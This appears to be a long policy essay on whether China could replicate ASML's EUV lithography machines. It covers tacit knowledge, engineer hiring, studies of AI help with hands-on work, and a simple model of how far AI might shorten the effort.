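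The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate and watch the vibration die away. Any friction at the thread lowers the measured quality factor (Q). In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the group did not measure a high Q until his second visit, in the summer of 1999.

The Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire, and the visitor brought fine Chinese silk. The thread needed a little grease, so he ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin, so the laboratory notebook recorded whose grease was on which thread. The visitor also used a shorter thread and a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him make many more attempts. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days after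 the Glasgow group would have accepted the result.

The Moscow group had published that grease was needed and that the clamp holding the thread was important. But no scientific vocabulary exists for how much grease is enough, or how much care a clamp needs. In other cases the Russians and the Scots were paying attention to different details, so the Russians did not know what to explain and the Scots did not know what to ask.

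The 20-year delay had causes besides missing tacit knowledge. Russian and Western physicists had poor contact during the Cold War, and some Westerners doubted the Russian results, which gave them less reason to persist. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the episode, calls the significance of tacit knowledge moot. Collins mentions an Australian group that reported repeating the result independently in July 1999. People can therefore rediscover unwritten know-how, especially once they are confident that success is possible.

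Know-how can also become unnecessary. Scientists may come to understand a step well enough to explain it, or a company may build a product that does it automatically. By 1974 firms were selling the gas laser that many physicists had struggled to build.

### Bombs, fabs and fighter aircraft

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that tacit knowledge matters even in nuclear weapons design, a field with well-understood physics and powerful computer models. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement that new staff learned by working with experienced colleagues. They concluded that if a generation of designers retired without successors, a later one would have to reinvent part of the work.

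They also compared how long different countries took to build a first bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained detailed information about the American design, took four, and Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, took five. These times do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the later programmes also had to build their own factories for nuclear material, with less money. But they suggest that having the design saved less time than one might expect.

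Copying a chipmaking process can be difficult even for the company that developed it. Intel develops each new process in one plant and then transfers it to others. When those plants were free to make small changes, their yields often started out lower, so Intel adopted a rule called "Copy Exactly". The receiving plant has to reproduce everything that might affect the result, including the models of the tools, their settings, the suppliers of materials and even details of the piping, because Intel's engineers cannot be sure which details matter. The receiving plant's engineers also train at the original plant. China cannot follow this rule with EUV because it does not have ASML's full list of details.

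Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who also worked on the 2026 essay about ASML, argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that imitation has become harder as machines have become more complex. A modern weapon has far more parts that can interfere with one another, so more of the knowledge needed to build it comes from particular organisations' experience. They contrasted China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with Germany's response to the British battleship Dreadnought. Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years.

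China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and China has since built hundreds. Experts disagree about how closely it matches the F-22's performance. The longer delay fits the Gillis' argument, but the J-20 also shows that a determined state can eventually produce something very complex in large numbers. The two cases are a century apart and differ in more than complexity. Imperial Germany, for example, was already one of the world's leading industrial powers when it began to copy the Dreadnought.

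### What possession of an EUV machine would give

In the spring of 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and, according to Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China*, circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 taken out of service, none in China. ASML says that it can detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help.

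Senior US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped components for EUV machines to China, along with special equipment for transporting them. They refused to show this evidence or to say whether they knew of a complete machine in China. ASML denied these shipments too. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported in July that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that China had a complete machine, though some believed components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies. The Dutch trade minister said his government was not investigating the claim.

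Gilli and colleagues expect that, if the suspicion were true, a machine or large parts of one could help China work faster on individual components and learn some of ASML's design choices. But they argue that integration is closer to an art than to a written science. China would not learn from the machine why ASML had rejected the alternatives, how its engineers solved faults along the way, or how they and their suppliers agree on a change.

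China would also have to keep the machine running, which takes spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support engineers working twelve-hour shifts in chip factories around the world. That figure probably covers all of ASML's machines, most of which are not EUV, so it does not show how many people each EUV machine needs. A new engineer trains for nearly a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who felt a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the machine would have stopped at once.

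An ASML machine that China could keep running would be more useful than Gilli and colleagues' account suggests. Engineers could replace one part at a time with a Chinese one and see what changed. That would teach them which tolerances matter, something Collins's laser builders could not learn from drawings. The engineers could also collect data on how a properly working machine behaves. A broken machine or a collection of parts would be much less useful for this.

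In their essay, Gilli and colleagues go beyond export controls and suggest that Western governments encourage China to waste its engineers' time copying technologies it cannot reproduce. But if the engineers learn enough from the copying to build their own machines, this policy would help China.

### Know-how that moves with people

Unwritten know-how can cross borders quickly when the people who have it change jobs. Liang Mong-song spent about 17 years at TSMC, then joined Samsung, where he is widely credited with helping it catch up in advanced transistors. TSMC sued him, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. When he became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017, the company had difficulty making 28 nm chips. Two years later it was producing 14 nm chips.

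In a leaked letter from December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of chips, from 28 to 7 nm, in about three years. He was threatening to resign, so he had reason to stress his achievements, but SMIC did sell 7 nm chips in 2022. Other recruits from TSMC and Samsung also helped.

Liang knew from experience which sequences of steps worked, and SMIC already had much the same machines as his former employers. His 2,000 colleagues could test his suggestions on real wafers straight away. An engineer who leaves ASML for a Chinese project won't have the same machine or suppliers.

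Former ASML engineers have nevertheless helped China build its EUV prototype in Shenzhen. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that they worked under false names. ASML told The Economist that it cannot control where former employees go, but that confidentiality agreements bind them and it has won some court cases over stolen trade secrets. Stolen documents can also save a team time, but they cannot supply know-how that was never written down.

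The prototype suggests that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, written after the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale in November 2019, cited the tacit knowledge of ASML's tens of thousands of employees as one of the obstacles. CSET saw "little chance" of a Chinese company making an EUV machine in the foreseeable future. If Reuters' sources are right, a Chinese team had a machine that produced EUV light little more than five years later. Hiring got China to that stage faster than CSET expected, but the machine still had not made working chips, so CSET may yet be right about a commercial one.

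In 2003 Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used patents to study when firms learn from the engineers they hire. They followed engineers who moved from American semiconductor firms to foreign ones. The new employers learned more when the engineers had expertise the firm lacked, and when the engineers worked outside the firm's core technology. Both conditions could favour China's young lithography companies. But patents show only the part of an engineer's knowledge that a firm has written down.

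No recruit brings all of an organisation's knowledge. A former head of light-source development may know why ASML chose a certain droplet spacing, but not how Zeiss corrects a mirror. Even a complete set of specialists would have learned to work together through ASML's procedures and with ASML's suppliers, so China would have to build new working relationships.

### Learning from examples

An AI model can learn to follow a rule that nobody has stated. In 2001 Collins gave speaking one's native language as an example of an ability that people pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from huge numbers of examples, although nobody gave them a full set of rules. This weakens the idea that machines cannot learn unwritten knowledge. It also shows that they need many recorded examples, which language models had because people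 had already written billions of good sentences.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a case in which AI passed on the habits of skilled workers. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations and marked the ones that ended well, so it could learn what the best agents did differently. Agents with the assistant solved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced barely improved.

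The results, published in 2023, are good evidence that AI can pass on know-how that the experts have not written down themselves. But the agents' work suited AI unusually well, because all of it was text, the company had stored it, and each conversation had a result within the hour. An engineer adjusting an EUV source uses sight, touch and sound as well as written messages, and may wait months to find out whether the adjustment harmed the collector.

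Chipmaking does produce other records. Tools log pressures, temperatures and voltages many times a second, inspection machines photograph faults, and technicians write up their repairs. A model trained on these records could learn that a slight change in cooling-water pressure usually precedes a hose leak, and might detect the problem earlier than an engineer would by touch. AI could also compare the logs of two supposedly identical machines and find a difference that nobody had thought to mention, such as the transformer in Collins's laser study.

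Models could also help a country learn more from the people it manages to hire, by interviewing a former ASML engineer for weeks and checking one person's account against another's. The Shenzhen project's films of graduates taking components apart could become training material, though nobody has reported that the team uses them this way. The films would mostly show beginners finding out how parts fit, which is less useful than footage of ASML experts doing the same job correctly.

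Much of the value of experience is knowing what to leave out, as the best engineer in Lam Research's contest did. A general model may have learned some of this from published research, but it is less likely to have learned the quirks of a particular machine.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best test so far of whether AI can help beginners with unfamiliar physical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone on five standard tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with goals but no instructions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The judges did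 not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few finished that the difference means very little. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

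Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the chance of success by a quarter to AI more than doubling it. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, though they did not complete the whole sequence more often. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

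AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of beginners with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep everything sterile and tell whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it, and they had no teacher. AI did worst at assembling DNA, where the models often made mistakes about things that can be written down, such as which sequences and materials to use.

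The trial therefore only weakly supports the claim that AI can handle facts but not hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to put into words. Anyone can find good videos of standard laboratory work online, but neither a beginner nor an AI developer can find anything similar for the inside of an EUV source.

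These results have several limits as a guide to chipmaking. The participants were beginners, whereas an EUV project employs specialists who ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Two-fifths of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and people who used it more did not do better. The participants also had only eight weeks, while an industrial team has years. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may make far fewer mistakes about DNA, but no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, though the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

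### Robots and skilled hands

Robots can also learn through practice, which advice cannot replace. In 2024 Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that one to two and a half hours of practice per task was enough for robot arms to learn tasks such as pushing a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. People demonstrated each task, then corrected the robots' mistakes as they practised. By the end, the robots succeeded nearly every time and worked faster than robots that had only imitated people.

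These tasks allow errors many thousands of times larger than those an EUV machine permits. The difference matters less because technicians fit a part, measure the result and make small adjustments, rather than placing mirrors to a fraction of a nanometre by hand. A robot might learn to work the same way. But Luo's robots could fail hundreds of times without doing much harm. Nobody would let a robot practise like that on a Zeiss mirror, and a broken hose inside a vacuum chamber could contaminate much of the machine.

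Automation can also remove the need for a skill. Makers of precision optics once depended heavily on polishers with a feel for glass. They now measure the surface and use computer-controlled tools, including ion beams, to remove material where there is too much. Rivals can now copy this step without such polishers, but they need the measuring instrument, the ion-beam machine and knowledge of how both go wrong. Part of the know-how is now built into this equipment, which may be hard to buy.

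### Whose records?

The companies with the best data for training such models are the ones a rival is trying to replace. ASML sees how its machines behave at all its customers, Zeiss has decades of measurements of its mirrors, and TSMC knows which small deviations have ruined chips. ASML can also apply AI to its own data. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to use Mistral's models in its products and operations. AI could therefore widen chokepoint holders' lead as well as help others catch up.

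ASML learns about rare faults much faster than a newcomer can because far more of its machines are running. Suppose a fault occurs on average once every ten years in each machine. Across the 314 EUV machines that ASML counts as operating, it would occur about 31 times a year. If Aishengna builds its planned 25 immersion machines by the end of 2027, it would see a fault that rare two or three times a year. AI can learn more from each case, but it has little to learn from until the fault has occurred at least once.

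Data from another plant would not fully solve the problem, because each plant has its own conditions. TSMC had all its records when it built a factory in Arizona, but in 2023 it postponed production there by a year, citing a lack of skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It began volume production in late 2024, and an executive said yields in early trials were slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. A company with its own records and experienced staff can evidently reproduce its know-how abroad, but a rival would have to do so with fewer records and fewer experienced people.

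Even if China led in AI, it would start with few records of EUV production. It could give its models the logs of SMIC's ASML machines, the experience of former ASML staff and all the data from its own prototypes. The most valuable records would come only after chipmakers began to use Chinese machines every day. AI agents on the machines could then store every command, measurement and mistake, and share lessons from one plant with all the others at once. A team that worked this way from the start might record more of its know-how than ASML's engineers did.

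If the United States led in AI, it would be much closer to the existing know-how. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, Intel runs EUV machines in Oregon, and many of the people who maintain such machines already live in America. But ASML controls its data and would have little reason to share them to help build a competitor. It might agree to share them for a joint project, or to move more of its production to the United States. Either would give Americans more of the know-how but leave ASML in control of much of the technology.

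## How much could advanced AI shorten the whole effort?

Advanced AI could help China build an EUV machine several years sooner. But even if AI did all the design and analysis instantly, years of building, testing and qualification would remain. How much time AI saves therefore depends mainly on whether it can also speed up this physical work.

Few people have tried to calculate how much sooner AI would deliver any specific advance. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI could name only one person who had done so publicly, Damon Binder, who studied energy production. For lithography, a simple model can at least show which assumptions matter.

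### A model of serial stages

Suppose that a project consists of n stages, and each has to finish before the next can start. The total time is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ,

where t is the time a stage would take without AI and s is how many times as fast AI makes it. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits the gains in mask correction, applied to years instead of computing time.

The following example is illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of how the time in an EUV programme divides between desk work and physical work. A programme that begins at the start of 2025 would take twelve years without AI and finish at the start of 2037, the earliest of the baseline dates for EUV. AI starts to help at the beginning of 2028, when nine years remain. Desk work (design, analysis and software) makes up 40 percent of the remaining time, or 3.6 years. Physical work (fabrication,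 testing and qualification) makes up the other 60 percent, or 5.4 years. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast and leaves the physical work unchanged, the remaining time is

3.6/10 + 5.4 ≈ 5.8 years,

and the programme ends in late 2033. If the physical work also goes 1.5 times as fast, about 4.0 years remain and the programme ends around the start of 2032. If the desk work takes no time at all but the physical work is unchanged, 5.4 years remain and the programme still ends in 2033.

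| Assumptions | Years needed from 2028 | End of programme |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 9.0 | Start of 2037 |
| Desk work 10 times as fast (main example) | 5.8 | Late 2033 |
| Desk work only twice as fast | 7.2 | Early 2035 |
| Desk work instant | 5.4 | Mid-2033 |
| Main example, physical work 1.5 times as fast | 4.0 | About the start of 2032 |
| Main example, physical work 3 times as fast | 2.2 | Early 2030 |
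| Main example, but 80% of the work is physical | 7.4 | Mid-2035 |
| Main example, but 40% of the work is physical | 4.1 | Early 2032 |
| Main example, but AI helps only from 2031 | 6.8 | Late 2034 |
| Main example, but 14 years without AI | 7.0 | Start of 2035 |

Once desk work is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves at most four more months. Making physical work 2.5 times as fast, without speeding up desk work, would save as much time as the tenfold speedup of desk work in the main example.

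The 40 percent for desk work may be too high, because it should include only desk work that the rest of the project has to wait for. Control software that programmers write while a supplier polishes the mirrors does not count. Design also tends to come early and testing late, so if the AI arrives in 2031, there might be less desk work left than assumed in the table.

### How long the physical work takes

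Much of the physical work consists of repeated attempts. The 5.4 years in the example could be 18 rounds of building and testing, each lasting 3.6 months. If better simulation let engineers skip six rounds, the physical work would take 3.6 years, without any machine running faster. That is the 1.5-fold speed-up in the table.

Few public figures exist for how long each stage takes. Most of those below come from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States. Its durations are rough estimates, and the engineer relied heavily on an AI model for the research and writing. The post also gives ASML's output of EUV machines as both 65 a quarter and 65 a year. The figure for optics is the time ASML took to redesign the optics for its latest machines, including desk work.

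| Stage | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new EUV optics | More than 8 years | Simulating designs, polishing several mirrors at once |
| Assembling an EUV machine and installing it in a fab | 7–9 months | Building several machines at once |
| Running a wafer through a fab | Up to several months | Measuring it partway through |
| Raising the yield of a leading-edge process | 1–2 years | Learning more from each run |
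| Running new equipment to expose early failures | Weeks to months | Testing several machines at once |
| Building a leading-edge fab | 2–4 years | Starting before the machines are ready |

Software can design an EUV mirror and predict how it will bend when warm, but making one takes repeated rounds of polishing and measuring. A factory could work on many mirrors at once, which would help if some fail, though each would still need its own rounds. AI could reduce the number of rounds by predicting more accurately how much material each polishing pass will remove.

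**Wafers.** Engineers can measure a pattern in the photoresist soon after the scanner prints it, so they can often correct focus and overlay without waiting for a finished chip. Electrical faults take much longer to appear. The Samsung engineer says that a change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and that some faults show up only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day.

Engineers can find random failures faster by testing many machines at once. If a machine fails on average once every M hours, the chance that it runs for τ hours without failing is e^(−τ/M), so engineers need about 3,000 hours in total without a failure to be 95 percent confident that M is above 1,000 hours. One machine takes four months to reach that total, and ten machines take less than two weeks. Testing more machines for less time does not work for wear, because ten collector mirrors that each run for five weeks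 do not show what tin and fast ions do to one mirror in a year. Engineers can fire the source more often to age the mirror faster, but that also changes the heat and the flow of hydrogen, so the result may not hold for normal use.

**Factories.** China already has fabs and could prepare space for EUV machines while engineers are still developing them. A new building need not lengthen the project unless the machine's size, power needs or cooling needs change late.

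We can use these durations to roughly check the 5.4-year figure. Suppose China needs two more generations of machine, a full prototype and then a production model, and each takes eight months to assemble and install and another one to two years to reach a good yield. The two generations would then take 3.3 to 5.3 years if done one after the other. The total could be longer because a newcomer would probably assemble its machines more slowly than ASML does, or shorter because the prototype would not need a commercial yield.

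The AI Futures Project does not settle how much of China's effort has to happen in sequence. At the least, China needs the parts before it can integrate them.

### The case for a large saving

The most detailed case that AI could speed up technology dramatically is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought thinks AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

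Forethought expects AI systems to match the combined research work of all human scientists within about two decades, and possibly much sooner. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Making a century of progress in a decade would take only about a 600-fold increase, even after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work.

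Forethought accepts that experiments and equipment would slow progress, and raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for them, but argues that they would not prevent the acceleration. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it could speed up through mathematics and computer science even if particle physics made no progress. Researchers could use AI to put the equivalent of millions of years of work into choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Society would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, first with human workers whom AI directs and later with robots.

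The point about averages does not help a country that needs one particular machine, since lithography could be among the slow fields. If progress on EUV itself went ten times as fast, the nine years in the example would shrink to about eleven months. To meet that timeline, the physical work would have to go six times as fast even if the desk work took no time.

AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to learn more from each experiment, and expects further gains from better simulation and automated laboratories. It also points out that EUV machines rely on millions of lines of code, which coding agents could already help write. Robots could later help produce the machines.

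In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the extremes. He has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, but he lists limits on even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and physical laws. He names hardware and materials science among the fields where experiments take a fixed time. When each experiment builds on the last, he writes, a project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration.

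Amodei expects these limits to loosen as AI finds new ways to experiment. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast, partly because most of them are independent, so scientists can pursue many at once. Developing an EUV machine benefits less from parallel work because the machine works only when all its parts work together.

A more radical possibility is that AI would also take over physical labour. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about every year instead of every few decades. A country with such an economy could build dozens of test machines where China now has one. But it would need capable robots before any of this began, and it would still have to find out how to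 make the first good machine. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder about this work, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

### The case for a small saving

Economists who study bottlenecks expect the slow tasks to limit the gains from the fast ones. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that a laboratory pays for out of a fixed budget. For a typical strength of bottleneck, the greatest possible speed-up is

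1 / (1 − s)²,

where s is the share of the budget that goes to tasks AI can do with unlimited productivity. If that share is one-third, progress becomes at most 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or materials, the limit is 1.44.

Jones's model is more optimistic than the serial one, which limits the speedup to 1.5 times when the automated share is one-third. In Jones's model, the laboratory speeds up the remaining tasks by spending the money it saves on automated ones. If the 40 percent for desk work in the EUV example were also its share of the budget, Jones's formula would cut nine years to 3.2, and the programme would end in early 2031. But this works only for tasks that more spending can speed up. More money can buy more test machines, but it can't age a mirror by a year in a month without changing the test.

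The typical bottleneck strength comes from an earlier study, co-written by Jones, that estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at differences between people in research teams, so it may not apply to AI. Jones also calculates that AI, however intelligent, would have to take over about half of human researchers' current tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

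Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks set such a firm limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still accelerate without limit if tasks are automated fast enough.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* adds that much technical progress comes from outside formal research. It estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The rest comes from investment in equipment and from sources such as better management and learning by doing. Learning by doing matters a great deal to chipmakers, who raise their yields largely by running wafers and fixing what goes wrong.

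Research jobs also involve more than reasoning. Epoch AI reviewed 14 typical tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. It expects AI to eventually speed up technological progress greatly, but only after AI has automated much of the ordinary economy, including the work that supports experiments.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations are slow to adopt AI, especially where mistakes are costly. In a fab, one bad batch of photoresist can cost half a billion dollars, so a chipmaker has good reason to test an AI-designed tool for as long as any other.

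The Samsung engineer's forecast is also cautious, and the engineer calls it ultimately a guess. The engineer expects that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the world's capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year instead of 14 percent. The forecast covers only the next two to three years and the expansion of an existing industry, so it is weak evidence of how fast a country could replicate a machine it lacks.

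### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that experiments take time, but they disagree about how many a very capable AI would need. A programme could make physical work six times as fast by cutting the 18 rounds in the example to six and halving the length of each, to a little under two months. Forethought's argument implies that enough thinking between rounds could reduce their number by roughly that much. Halving their length is harder if a round has to include finished chips, because a wafer can take months to get through the fab.

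The number of rounds depends largely on how good the simulations are. Forethought expects simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. The Samsung engineer doubts that this will work for yield, because thousands of steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands, and sensors miss some of the causes. Both could be right about different parts of an EUV programme. Engineers understand optics and mirror heating well enough to simulate much of both. They are much less able to predict where tin will settle after months of use, and China has few records from working machines to check a simulation against.

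Robots would probably help less with building the first working machine than with building many laboratories, factories and machines at once. A prototype needs a few hundred skilled people, and AI could direct them long before robots could replace them. The Samsung engineer believes even the shortage of fab technicians is mainly a training problem, since entry-level courses can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

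Speeding up the physical work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 seems possible if AI improves the choice of experiments about as much in real fabs as it has in simulated ones. In the example, that would end the programme in 2031 or around the start of 2032. A sixfold speed-up would require simulations that can replace most tests of complete machines, which nobody has demonstrated. All these dates also assume that AI makes the desk work ten times as fast from 2028.

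### Can AI do the desk work yet?

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how well AI can do research on its own. AI companies report rapid progress with their own research. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that one of its models had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller one. Most independent tests give an AI agent a score to improve, such as the speed of a program, whereas real research also involves deciding what to try and when to give up.

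Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on these decisions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's input data have changed. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper on each question. They could search the web, but the human researchers' answers were not online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

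Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault, although most of the experts the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But their research judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and both used less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers told them the research design was flawed, they mostly added caveats and carried on.

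One agent tried a few methods, saw them fail and concluded that no method of that kind could work. This habit would set back hardware research. An agent that reasoned this way might have given up on tin droplets in 2010, when ASML's first prototype produced only 1 watt.

The test is a limited guide to lithography. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but more capable models have come out since. Copying a known machine also needs less originality than a NeurIPS paper. Much of the remaining desk work is engineering, which the agents did well. Their weaknesses would matter more in finding out why a machine drifts, because engineers have to decide which explanations deserve another month of tests.

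For now, the results suggest that AI could greatly speed up specific desk tasks but could not run the whole programme without experienced people. In the example, the programme finishes in early 2035 if AI only doubles the speed of desk work.

### Who would have the AI

China could get much of this benefit without leading in AI. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, and nobody can take it back. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. China's own models have sometimes been more than a year behind.

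In the example, if AI starts to help in 2029 instead of 2028, this one-year lag delays the end of the programme by only about four months, because most of the remaining work is physical. A three-month lag delays it by about one month.

The real disadvantage could be larger. Companies can keep their best models for internal use, and models that differ slightly on a benchmark might differ more in research that lasts for months. China also has fewer advanced chips to run large numbers of agents. If that shortage reduced the desk speed-up from tenfold to fivefold, the programme would take about four months longer. If the speed-up fell to twofold, the delay would be almost a year and a half.

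If the United States led in AI, it would get the best models first, but it would still need to build and test a machine. Its lead would save little time unless it started its own programme or persuaded ASML to cooperate.

In the example, making physical work 1.5 times as fast saves 1.8 years, five times as much as getting the AI a year earlier would. Factories and skilled workers may therefore matter more than having the best model. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build the most advanced AI and still win the industrial race that follows.

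## Could AI find a way around a chokepoint instead of copying it?

A country that copies ASML has to repeat decades of trial and error while ASML keeps learning. It could start less far behind with a different technology, because nobody has decades of experience using that technology in production. Gilli and colleagues therefore call leapfrogging China's "most rational bet", although they think none of the alternatives is close to displacing ASML's machines.

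CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites electric cars as a precedent, arguing that Chinese companies such as BYD came to lead the market without first mastering petrol engines. But an electric car can use existing roads, whereas a new lithography machine needs matching masks, resists and inspection tools. Its developers also start without experienced suppliers, customers or proof that the approach works in a factory.

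CSIS also notes that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when many thought optical lithography was near its limit. Optical lithography kept improving and won. CSIS takes this as a sign that EUV may not remain the leading technology, but the episode also shows the risk of betting against a technology that is still improving.

### Light from a particle accelerator

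Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light give off light when magnets bend their path. An undulator is a row of magnets with alternating poles that makes them wiggle. The wavelength of the light is

λ = λᵤ(1 + K²/2) / 2γ²,

where λᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, K depends on that distance and the magnets' strength, and γ is the electrons' total energy divided by their energy at rest. At 600 million electronvolts, magnets of 0.8 tesla that repeat about every 1.9 centimetres produce 13.5-nanometre light. There is no tin to dirty the mirrors.

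The light from N randomly spaced electrons has power proportional to N. If the electrons travel in bunches much shorter than the wavelength, their waves reinforce one another and the power grows with N². In a free-electron laser, the light gradually sorts the electrons into such bunches. Steady-state microbunching, which researchers at Tsinghua University are developing, uses a laser to keep electrons bunched as they circle a storage ring. *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (2024) explains that this is difficult because the bunches in today's rings are typically millimetres long, and EUV requires bunches nanometres long.

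Deng, Chao and colleagues (2026) review the earlier designs in *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source*. One could not make bunches shorter than 50 to 100 nanometres. Another needed a laser power of about a gigawatt, a thousand times what the best optical cavities can store. Deng and colleagues propose stretching the bunches first so that a weaker laser can shape them, compressing them just before the undulator, and then reversing every step before the next lap. In theory, the ring would produce 1,000 watts of EUV light.

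The team has not built this ring. Deng and colleagues expect the reversal to be imperfect, and still have to work out how the electrons disturb one another and how to keep the lasers synchronized with the electrons. In May 2026, Zhao and Pan were still presenting the magnet layout in *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching*. The main experiment so far used an existing ring and a laser with a wavelength almost 80 times that of EUV. Deng reports in *Steady state microbunching high power light source* that the bunches kept emitting coherent light for several laps after one pass through the laser. In 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology* relayed a report of plans for a lithography plant in Xiong'an based on this method, but no such plant seems to have opened.

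### xLight's shared light source

The American start-up xLight, chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to put a free-electron laser beside a chip factory. The installation would cover about 100 by 50 metres, and xLight hopes to produce its first wafers by 2028 (Jacobs, *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* confirms $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. In June 2026, xLight was trying to raise another $350 million (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*).

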